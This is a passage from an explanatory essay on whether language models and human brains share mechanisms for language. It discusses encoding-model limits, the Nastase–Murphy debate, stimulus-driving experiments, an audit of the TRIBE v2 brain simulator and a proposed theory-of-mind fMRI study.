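It is less clear how much we can learn about meaning from this result. Fodor and colleagues also asked people online to rate how similar the sentences were, and on the 918 pairs those ratings had almost no correlation with the brain responses. The hybrid model predicted the responses better than the ratings did, but even the best correlation was small (0.070). A transformer's failure to predict these scans is weak evidence that it understands the sentences differently from people, because people's own ratings hardly predict them either.

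The choice of RSA also affects this result, because RSA gives a system a lower score for representing the right features in different proportions, as the earlier example with two brain regions showed. A transformer could represent roles clearly but in a few directions that barely affect the overall similarity of two sentences. Current chatbots can usually say who brought the equipment, so that information must be available to them. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) describes the finding as a difference in how models and people organise meaning, and the evidence supports little more than that. The editors of *eLife* judged the evidence solid but noted that the sentences were highly controlled.

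### Many algorithms, one score

Carefully chosen sentences can separate two models that give different answers. They can't separate two that compute the same features in different ways, because an encoding model receives only the features. It also doesn't matter if the second model mixes those features differently. Let the first model's features at scan $t$ be $x_t$ and the second's be $Mx_t$, where $M$ is any mixing that can be undone. If weights $w$ predict a voxel from the first model, the weights $(M^{\top})^{-1}w$ predict it from the second, and the predictions are identical:

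$$(Mx_t)^{\top}(M^{\top})^{-1}w = x_t^{\top}w$$

Ridge regression may fit one version slightly better, because its penalty depends on the size of the weights. But the equation doesn't depend on the steps that produced $x_t$, so one model could have built a grammatical tree while the other used attention heads.

Noisy data and flexible fitting make the problem worse, since even models with different features become hard to tell apart. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out. It then used each fitted model in turn to generate artificial judgements, so that the correct model was known, and tested how well all 20 could predict them. The best predictor was not always the model that had generated the data. The study used human judgements rather than brain recordings, but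 it relied on the same kind of linear fitting as an encoding model.

One way to test explanations for a model's brain score is to check which of the model's properties rise and fall with it. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) did this with people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. Transformers predicted brain activity in all three languages, but neither surprisal nor intrinsic dimension, a measure of how complex a layer's features are, followed the same pattern across layers as the brain scores. That counts against two popular explanations, that models match the brain because both predict the next word or because both compress information. The intrinsic dimension result also conflicts with *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, which reported that intrinsic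 dimension strongly predicts a layer's match. The cross-lingual study raises the simpler possibility that the scores mostly reflect word meanings that models and brains both represent, and it calls alignment "less informative about shared computational mechanisms" than researchers have assumed.

### Do models and brains share principles?

*Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (Nastase, Zada and colleagues, 2026, *Neuron*) makes the best case that the match between models and the brain means more than successful prediction. It argues against a long tradition that explains language by rules operating on symbols, with separate theories for sounds, grammar and meaning. A classic argument for that tradition, from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, is that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", as if the mind filled in the slots of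 a formula.

Nastase and colleagues reply that no system built on such rules ever coped with everyday language, while language models do. They attribute this to two principles: language models represent every kind of linguistic structure as patterns across one large population of units, and they learn from the statistics of words in context instead of applying rules. English speakers say that something makes someone happy, sad or worried, or drives someone crazy or insane, but not that it drives someone sad. A language model learns which combinations occur, as it does with regular and irregular verbs, without needing the rule a linguist might look for. Even Fodor and Pylyshyn's formula depends on what goes in the slots, since "Tyler loves pancakes" is fine and "Pancakes love Tyler" is odd.

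Nastase and colleagues argue that brains also represent information in patterns across large populations of neurons, whose responses are graded and depend on context. The two systems known to master natural language therefore both use population codes, and the activity of one predicts the activity of the other. Nastase and colleagues think this is no coincidence. They conclude that language models are cognitively plausible models of the brain's computations and more economical than rule-based alternatives.

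*Scaling and Context Steer LLMs Along the Same Computational Path* (2025) reports that language models and brains generate representations in a similar order. People listened to ten hours of an audiobook, and the early layers of 17 models best matched the listeners' early brain responses. This is evidence that models and brains are similar in how they form representations, as well as in the representations themselves. It is fairly weak evidence, because any system that builds complex features out of simple ones would have to start with the simple ones.

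*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained language models to predict brain activity badly while keeping their general language modelling strong, then compared them with well-matched brain-aligned models on more than 200 tasks. The brain-misaligned models were less competent with language. Whatever the brain match depends on apparently helps the models with language, which would be surprising if the match came only from word counts and sentence position.

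Murphy (2026) replied in *No country for old linguists* in September, before the journal's October issue. He is persuaded by the case against dividing the cortex neatly into one area per language function, and he agrees that a match between representations can constrain hypotheses about mechanisms. For example, if only context-sensitive features predict a region's activity, that is evidence against a theory that the region ignores context.

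Murphy objects that a match cannot identify the mechanism. Nastase and colleagues acknowledge that an encoding model can capture what neural activity represents without establishing a shared architecture or algorithm. Yet Murphy argues that they go on to speak of "shared computational principles" and even of a "fully mechanistic model" of language. He describes the gap as logical, causal and computational underdetermination. Logically, a match does not imply a shared mechanism, even though a shared mechanism would produce a match. Causally, a feature that predicts a region's activity may play no part in what the region does. Computationally, different algorithms can produce the same features.

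The answer depends largely on what counts as a principle. "Represent language across a large population and learn from context" describes a huge family of systems rather than a specific algorithm. Hadidi and colleagues found that transformers did not consistently outperform RWKV models, which process text recurrently, one word at a time, at predicting brain activity. This fits Nastase and colleagues' claim that the general strategy matters. It also supports Murphy's objection, because two designs with quite different internal steps got similar scores, and the brain could resemble either one or neither. The broad claim is compatible with that objection, but brain scores alone can't justify the term "fully mechanistic model".

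The models with explicit roles performed better in the word-order study, but this does not settle the dispute in favour of rules. A population of neurons could keep the doer and the recipient apart without symbols, by representing them in different directions. The most successful model in the study, the hybrid, is itself made of vectors.

### What this means for interpretable features

Studies that use interpretable features have already dealt with many simple confounds. According to Nastase's review, the attention-head study by Kumar and colleagues used contiguous splits. Rahimi and colleagues controlled for sound and word rate in their attribution study. Lepori and colleagues used standalone sentences that all had the same number of words, so neither length nor position in a passage could produce the match. However, one of their most frequently selected features still partly measured how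 common the words were.

Position within a story is a bigger worry because few researchers control for it. According to Hadidi and colleagues, an earlier study found signals related to position in the first 100 seconds of stories, and they saw similar effects in their own story data. Position also produced the sudden jump in the score of Mehta and colleagues' AI agent. They could trace the jump because the agent's features were readable code.

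The critics and the researchers who use named features make the same calculation but interpret it differently. Shimizu and colleagues found that named features explain about 80% of what a speech model explains about the brain, and presented this as progress in understanding the match. Hadidi and colleagues found that position, word rate and static word vectors explain over 80% of what GPT2-XL explains, and presented this as a reason for doubt. The difference is that some features, such as phonemes and meanings, are more informative about language than others, such as sentence length. Naming the features is therefore part of the answer to the critics, provided that the list includes simple ones such as position and word rate.

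Sentences with swapped roles are a harder test for many of these methods. Most of the yes-or-no questions quoted in these studies, such as "Does the input mention a specific location?", have the same answer regardless of who brought the equipment to whom. Researchers could fix this by adding questions about who is acting on whom and testing them on sentences like Fodor and colleagues'. Shimizu and colleagues already included each word's grammatical role, and the two models that did best in the word-order study both label roles explicitly.

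Naming features does not resolve the underdetermination. A named feature identifies a property that a voxel's activity follows, but two systems can arrive at that property by different steps. Sparse features have an additional problem, because retraining the autoencoder may change the individual features. Better features and cleaner regressions will describe what the brain represents more accurately, but choosing between algorithms that produce the same features requires evidence about the steps in between.

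## What experiments would show that a mechanism is shared?

In the most convincing experiment, researchers would start with a step in a model's computation that they had confirmed by changing it. They would use that step to predict how brain activity changes when people read a particular sentence, or when part of the brain is disrupted. Their prediction would have to be right, and a rival account of the same ability would have to make a different prediction that turned out wrong. No study of human language appears to have done all of this, but several have done parts of it. The most impressive used language models to choose or write text that raised activity in targeted parts of people's brains.

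A claim that brains and language models share a mechanism also has to specify the level of explanation it is about. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) argues that there is no single correct way to divide a system into parts. For example, one explanation can treat a neuron's firing as a basic step, while another might explain the firing itself by describing how channels in the cell open and close.

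### What each test rules out

| Test | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The explanation stays the same after retraining and with other methods | An accident of one training run or one method |
| Simple stimulus properties and untrained networks predict the brain less well | A match due to word rate, position or the network's design |
| Researchers fix the prediction before they see the data | A layer, region or measure that worked by luck |
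| The prediction holds for new people and new stimuli | A pattern peculiar to one set of recordings |
| Changing the step in the model changes its behaviour as claimed | Information that the model carries but does not use |
| Changing the stimulus or the brain has the predicted effect | A property that only accompanies the real cause |
| A rival mechanism fails the same test | A result that many mechanisms would produce |

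The first tests require the fewest resources, mostly computing time and existing recordings. Most studies of brain alignment test, at most, whether their results hold for new people and new stimuli.

Researchers should measure two effects of intervening in the model. Suppose they think that certain attention heads track who did what to whom, and that a brain region does the same. If they are right, disabling the heads should make the model confuse the biter with the bitten in "the dog bit the man", while leaving its vocabulary intact. It should also make the model worse at predicting that region's activity. If only the behaviour gets worse, the brain match depends on something else in the model. If only the brain match gets worse, the heads carry information that matches the brain but that the model does not need.

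Even then, Vilas and colleagues' warning against mistaking a location for an explanation applies. If nobody has identified the steps a circuit performs, a neuroscientist can only look for another region that matters.

### Trying the methods on a known system

In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested neuroscience's methods on a machine that engineers already understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they simulated a chip from early home computers as it ran three video games, and treated its transistors like neurons. Disabling some transistors stopped Donkey Kong from starting but not the other two games. These transistors did simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that happened to matter for only that game. If they had been cells in a brain, researchers might have concluded that they were specialized for Donkey Kong. The activity of some other transistors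 tracked the brightness of a pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it.

These results show that the interventions in the table can be misleading. A lesion with a specific effect is causal evidence, but it suggested the wrong explanation here, even though the system had no noise and no hidden parts.

Interpretability researchers can build their own test systems. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. Researchers can then check whether an interpretability method recovers the program.

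A similar test could check the methods used to compare models with the brain. Researchers could build two networks that give the same answers by different steps, like the cash registers that add in decimal and in binary. They could blend the decimal network's units into artificial voxels, blur the signal over time and add noise. A method for detecting shared mechanisms should then match these voxels to a separately built decimal network, and not to the binary one. If the method fails this test, where the correct match is known, its results can't support a claim about people.

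### Choosing stimuli to control the brain

Researchers can test an encoding model more rigorously by using it to choose stimuli that should push brain activity to an extreme. Places and travel tend to come up together in ordinary stories, so a model that tracks travel may predict the activity of a voxel that responds to places. But the sentence with the highest predicted response might be about packing a suitcase. If the voxel responds weakly to that sentence, the researchers can see that the model is tracking the wrong feature.

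In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) applied this idea to V4, the visual area that responds to the curvature of outlines. They used an artificial network to generate new images for monkeys, each designed to produce a particular pattern of activity. The images made targeted sites fire beyond their naturally occurring levels. The researchers also gained considerable, though imperfect, independent control over groups of sites. Independent control matters because a very bright or busy image might raise activity everywhere, which would reveal little about what any one site responds to most.

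Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues did the equivalent with sentences in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024). Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in a scanner. The researchers averaged the response of the left-hemisphere language network and fitted a regression to predict it from layer 22 of GPT2-XL. On held-out sentences, the predictions correlated with the responses at 0.38, against a noise ceiling of 0.56.

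They then ran about 1.8 million sentences through the model and picked the 250 with the highest predicted responses and the 250 with the lowest. "Turin loves me not, nor will" was predicted to drive the network, and "We were sitting on the couch" was predicted to suppress it. Three new people read these 500 sentences mixed in with the original 1,000. Their responses were 85.7% higher for the "drive" sentences than for the originals, and 97.5% lower for the "suppress" sentences. When four more people read each kind of sentence in blocks, the responses were 12.9% higher and 56.6% lower, respectively.

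The predictions also worked for individual sentences, correlating with the new people's responses at 0.43 across all 1,500. Tuckute and colleagues estimated that a perfect model would reach only 0.62, because people differ and scans are noisy. Among the 1,000 ordinary sentences, the correlation was 0.30 out of a possible 0.39.

This is a strong result on several of the tests in the table. The researchers chose specific sentences in advance, and the predictions held for new sentences and new people. Each sentence had six words and stood alone, so the number of words and position in a story could not explain the difference.

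It is much weaker evidence about mechanism. The "drive" sentences are strange, and the model may have relied mostly on that strangeness. Among the ordinary sentences, the probability GPT2-XL assigned to a sentence correlated with the brain response at −0.30, so less likely sentences tended to produce stronger responses. That correlation is as strong as the full encoding model's, although the two come from different groups of participants and are not strictly comparable. Ratings of grammaticality and plausibility explained some further variance. A brain could respond more to odd sentences for many reasons, few of which would require it to work like a transformer.

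Generating text was also harder than generating images. When Tuckute and colleagues gradually altered random sentences to raise or lower the predicted response, the results often resembled lists of words. The sentences altered to raise activity still increased it by 57%, but those altered to lower it did not work. The researchers suspect that the regression, which was fitted to real sentences, could not accurately predict responses to word lists.

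### Testing a description with new stories

SASC, the method for describing a voxel in words, produces hypotheses such as "this voxel responds to food preparation". In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested such hypotheses with new brain scans. They used encoding models of three people who had each heard 20 hours of stories, and chose 17 well-predicted voxels per person. A language model summarised the phrases that each voxel's encoding model responded to most. It then wrote new stories in which each paragraph centred on one voxel's description, and the same three people read them in the scanner.

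Of the 51 voxels, 41 responded more to their own paragraph than to the others, whereas about half would have done so if the descriptions were worthless. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations, and the researchers could expect at most 0.4 to 0.7 from a typical voxel. Many voxels also responded to paragraphs written for related descriptions, such as "directions" and "locations". Antonello and colleagues therefore warn against treating the descriptions as unique labels.

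The method is more informative when it has to separate regions that seem alike. Three areas respond to places: the retrosplenial cortex, the parahippocampal place area and the occipital place area. Stories written for any one of them activated all three. The researchers then looked for descriptions that would activate one area but not the other two, and wrote stories without the material the areas had in common. Location names selectively activated the retrosplenial cortex, and unappetising foods the parahippocampal place area. The description for the occipital place area, "spatial positioning and directions", still activated all three. The method therefore separated only two of the three areas, although Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments*, which announced that *Nature Neuroscience* had accepted the study, says that it "teased the three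 apart".

A description can pass an experimental test and still be a poor account of what a brain region does. The prediction that "unappetising foods" would activate a place area succeeded, so something about that text activates the area more than its neighbours, but recognising bad food is unlikely to be the area's function.

The study also shows why the tests should include stability. The researchers built encoding models from two language models, LLaMA and OPT, and measured how closely their predictions agreed on which phrases should excite each voxel. Voxels with closer agreement responded more to their paragraphs in the scanner, so an explanation that depends on the choice of language model is evidently less likely to hold in a brain. Still, stable candidates did not always respond as predicted. In a search for small specialised areas in the prefrontal cortex, 47 of 73 did so in one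 person, and only 21 of 128 in another.

Antonello and colleagues also tried to write text that would activate one part of the language network more than the rest, and could not. They take this as evidence that the network's regions do the same thing. The argument works only if the method would have detected a difference between them. The method also failed to isolate the occipital place area, which suggests that it can miss real differences, unless that area does not differ from its neighbours. Regions could also respond to the same content but process it differently.

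In this study, "causal" means only that when the researchers changed the text, the voxel's activity changed. That supports a description of what the voxel responds to in new stories, though not in new people. The language model that supplied the description could work quite differently from the brain, and the result would be the same.

### Choosing stimuli on which rivals disagree

Ordinary sentences are bad at separating rival models because good models mostly agree about them. Suppose one model is right, apart from noise, and a rival's predictions correlate with its predictions at $r_{12}$. The rival's correlation with the brain will then be

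$$r_{\text{rival}} = r_{12} \times r_{\text{right}}$$

If the right model scores 0.50 and its predictions correlate at 0.9 with a rival's, the rival scores 0.45, and a small study could easily rank them in the wrong order. If researchers instead pick sentences on which the two models' predictions correlate at −0.5, and the right model still scores 0.50, the rival scores −0.25.

Vision researchers have already generated pictures for which models' predictions differ. The same search would have suited Tuckute and colleagues' control experiment with sentences, since they found that BERT also predicted held-out responses well. Among 1.8 million sentences, there must be some for which GPT2-XL's features predict a strong response in the language network and BERT's features, or surprisal alone, predict a weak one.

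This approach can't help with rival mechanisms that produce identical features. For those, researchers need to measure the steps or disrupt them.

### Damage to a brain and damage to a model

Giving a person a new story changes only the brain's input. Doctors have long had evidence of what happens when a region of the brain stops working, because surgeons sometimes stimulate the cortex briefly before an operation, and strokes and tumours permanently damage parts of it. Ablating part of a model gives the same kind of evidence about the model.

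Direct comparisons between the two are scarce. *Comparison of Large Language Model with Aphasia* compares the internal activity of four language models, recorded after they had answered a prompt, with the brain's activity at rest. Patterns of activity can look alike for many reasons, so this doesn't test whether the same damage has the same effect. The ablation of language-selective units described earlier comes closer to such a test, since it impaired models' language much as damage to the language network impairs people's. But almost any system with specialised parts would lose language without the parts that handle it.

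The pattern of errors would be more revealing than a general loss of language, because it could rule out a rival explanation. Alfonso Caramazza and Edgar Zurif reported in 1976 that people with Broca's aphasia could understand sentences like "the apple that the boy is eating is red", where only one reading makes sense. They were close to guessing on sentences like "the girl that the boy is chasing is tall", where either person could be doing the chasing. If certain heads in a language model assign these roles in the way the damaged tissue once did, removing them should spare the first kind of sentence and impair the second. Removing heads that merely carry information over long distances might impair both.

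Brief brain stimulation is probably a better match for ablation than a stroke is, because the brain adjusts in the months after a stroke. Researchers could also compare stroke patients with a network that was trained further after some of its attention heads were removed.

### Why a simulated brain is not enough

Brain scanning is slow and expensive, so researchers may want to run experiments on a model of the brain instead. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presents TRIBE v2 as a "digital twin" of human neural activity that lets researchers test theories without needing people in every experiment. The model predicts fMRI responses across the brain from video, sound and text.

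The model in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* predicts brain responses very well. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) trained it on about 450 hours of brain scans from 25 people and tested it on 695 others. It predicted a group's average response better than most individual members' scans did. In simulated versions of classic experiments, it also identified the brain areas that respond to faces, places, bodies and written words, and correctly predicted that language areas respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of words.

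Strawa (2026), in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, tested TRIBE v2 on well-established facts about the sensory cortex. Neighbouring points in early visual cortex respond to neighbouring points in the visual field, and each hemisphere covers the opposite side. The primary auditory cortex has a similar map of pitch. Strawa first calibrated the analysis on two artificial models, one with planted maps and one without, then presented TRIBE v2 with the usual stimuli for finding these maps, including rotating chequered wedges and rising and falling tones.

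| Measure | Planted maps | No maps | TRIBE v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for the opposite side of the visual field (effect size) | 2.73 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Match to the human map of visual angle (correlation) | 0.997 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Spread of preferred pitches (octaves) | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.14 |
| Preference for moving dots in the motion area (effect size) | 3.95 | 3.90 | 4.31 |

Both artificial models had a planted response to motion. TRIBE v2 reproduced the response to motion in the right place, with 22% of its most motion-sensitive points in an area that covers 0.42% of the cortex. But it had no map of visual angle or pitch, so a researcher who trusted the simulation would have concluded that people lack two of the best-documented maps in the brain.

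The visual failure probably occurs because TRIBE v2 averages its video features over the whole picture before predicting brain activity, which discards information about where things are. The model does nothing comparable to the sound, so Strawa could not explain the missing pitch map.

The usual checks did not reveal a problem, because the standard mapping model fitted every point in the early visual areas well enough to pass. A map of distance from the centre of gaze was absent with the default rings but appeared when Strawa used larger ones. Its correlation with the human map was as high as 0.76, but it probably reflected a response to some overall property of the image. Someone who had tried only the larger rings might have reported the map as a discovery.

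A simulated response is derived from the recordings used for training and the networks that supply the features, so it contains no new observation of a brain and inherits any errors in either source. Jain, Vo and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* that a language model represents far from everything a phrase means. A theory about the missing part would fail in the simulation even if it were true of people. The simulation could also support a false theory about language models. TRIBE v2's text features come from a Llama model, so a simulated experiment that found a resemblance between Llama and the brain would partly be comparing Llama with itself.

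d'Ascoli and colleagues also suggest a more modest use, which is to screen experiments before anyone enters a scanner. That seems sensible. A simulation can run a thousand versions of an experiment overnight and pick out the few that should give the clearest result, and then people have to take part in those.

### A test of the "people" voxels

The voxels that seemed to prefer sentences about people are good candidates for this kind of experiment. Most lay in an area associated with theory of mind, but Lepori and colleagues did not test whether the voxels respond to people, to people's thoughts, or to something that tends to accompany both.

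The first step is to find the voxels again in new people, using the original 200 sentences and criteria. Five of the first eight participants clearly showed the pattern, so about 15 of 24 new people might show it too, although eight is too few to be confident of the rate. The researchers should report everyone who lacks the voxels, and count people, not voxels, as the independent observations.

In a separate session, each person would do a standard theory-of-mind localiser, reading short stories about someone with a mistaken belief and similar stories about an out-of-date photograph or map. Both require the reader to keep a false version of events in mind, but only the first involves a person's thoughts. The area that responds more to the belief stories is that person's theory-of-mind region. A second localiser, using sentences and made-up words, would locate the language network, because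 the original voxels were concentrated right next to it. The scans should cover both hemispheres, since Lepori and colleagues analysed only the left, where earlier studies have reported that the theory-of-mind region varies more between people.

The new sentences would then vary people and thoughts separately. The table shows one set of four sentences, with a 1 marking those that should produce a stronger response under each of three explanations.

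| Sentence | People | Thoughts | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse believed the parcel was still missing. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The report showed the parcel was still missing. | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The nurse carried the parcel to the station. | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The van carried the parcel to the station. | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Grammar" means that the voxel responds to a clause inside another clause. To isolate thoughts, the researchers would subtract the second response from the first, and then subtract the difference between the last two:

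$$(\text{believed} - \text{showed}) - (\text{nurse carried} - \text{van carried})$$

The result is 1 if the voxels respond to thoughts and 0 under either of the other explanations.

All four sentences have eight words. The researchers would write several hundred such sets, measure surprisal with two language models and keep the sets in which surprisal is balanced across the four versions. They should also balance token count and word frequency. None of the four sentences mentions an emotion or uses a word like "his", although the original profile included features for both. Further sets would add these one at a time.

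Before scanning anyone, the researchers would check that the features respond to the new sentences as their labels suggest, and publish the predicted response to each sentence using weights from the original data. They would also publish which results would count against them:

- If the voxels respond no more to the nurse than to the van, "people" is the wrong description, or at least too broad.
- If they respond to the nurse equally whether she is believing or carrying, they prefer people but show no sign of a preference for thoughts.
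- If they overlap with each person's own theory-of-mind region no more than other well-predicted voxels do, the original location was misleading.
- If a simple count of words for people predicts the responses equally well, the sparse features have added nothing.

The results would be informative only if the experiment could have detected the effect. For that, the localiser has to work in each person, and the voxels have to respond reliably to the new sentences. Otherwise, finding no effect might just reflect a noisy scan.

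The researchers could also test the model, much as suggested earlier for Gemma's general features, by removing the ten features in the original profile and checking whether Gemma gets worse at predicting what people in a story do or think. If it does not, there would be no reason to think that how Gemma handles people tells us anything about how the brain does.

Even if every prediction were correct, the experiment would not show how the brain works out what someone thinks. To compare mechanisms, researchers would need a task that people could solve through at least two different sequences of steps. Suppose Anna puts a key in a drawer and leaves the room, and Ben then moves the key to a shelf. A reader might register Anna's mistaken belief as soon as Ben moves the key, or work it out only when asked where she will look, but would answer "the drawer" either way.

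Activation patching could show which of these a language model does. The researchers would give the model a second version of the story in which Anna stays and watches, so that the right answer is "the shelf". They would copy the activations from the sentence about Ben in this version into the same sentence in the original. If the model's answer changes to "the shelf", the model had already worked out Anna's belief by that sentence. If the answer stays the same, the model probably works it out later.

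Each sequence implies a different time course of brain activity, which MEG or electrodes inside the skull could track. If people register the belief early, their brain activity should differ between the two versions as soon as Ben moves the key. If they work it out late, the difference should appear only when the question is asked. A control story in which Ben moves something Anna has never seen would separate the effect of her mistaken belief from the effect of her absence. If the model computed the belief only at the question and people registered it earlier, they would be reaching the same answer by different steps, even if the model predicted activity in the "people" voxels well.
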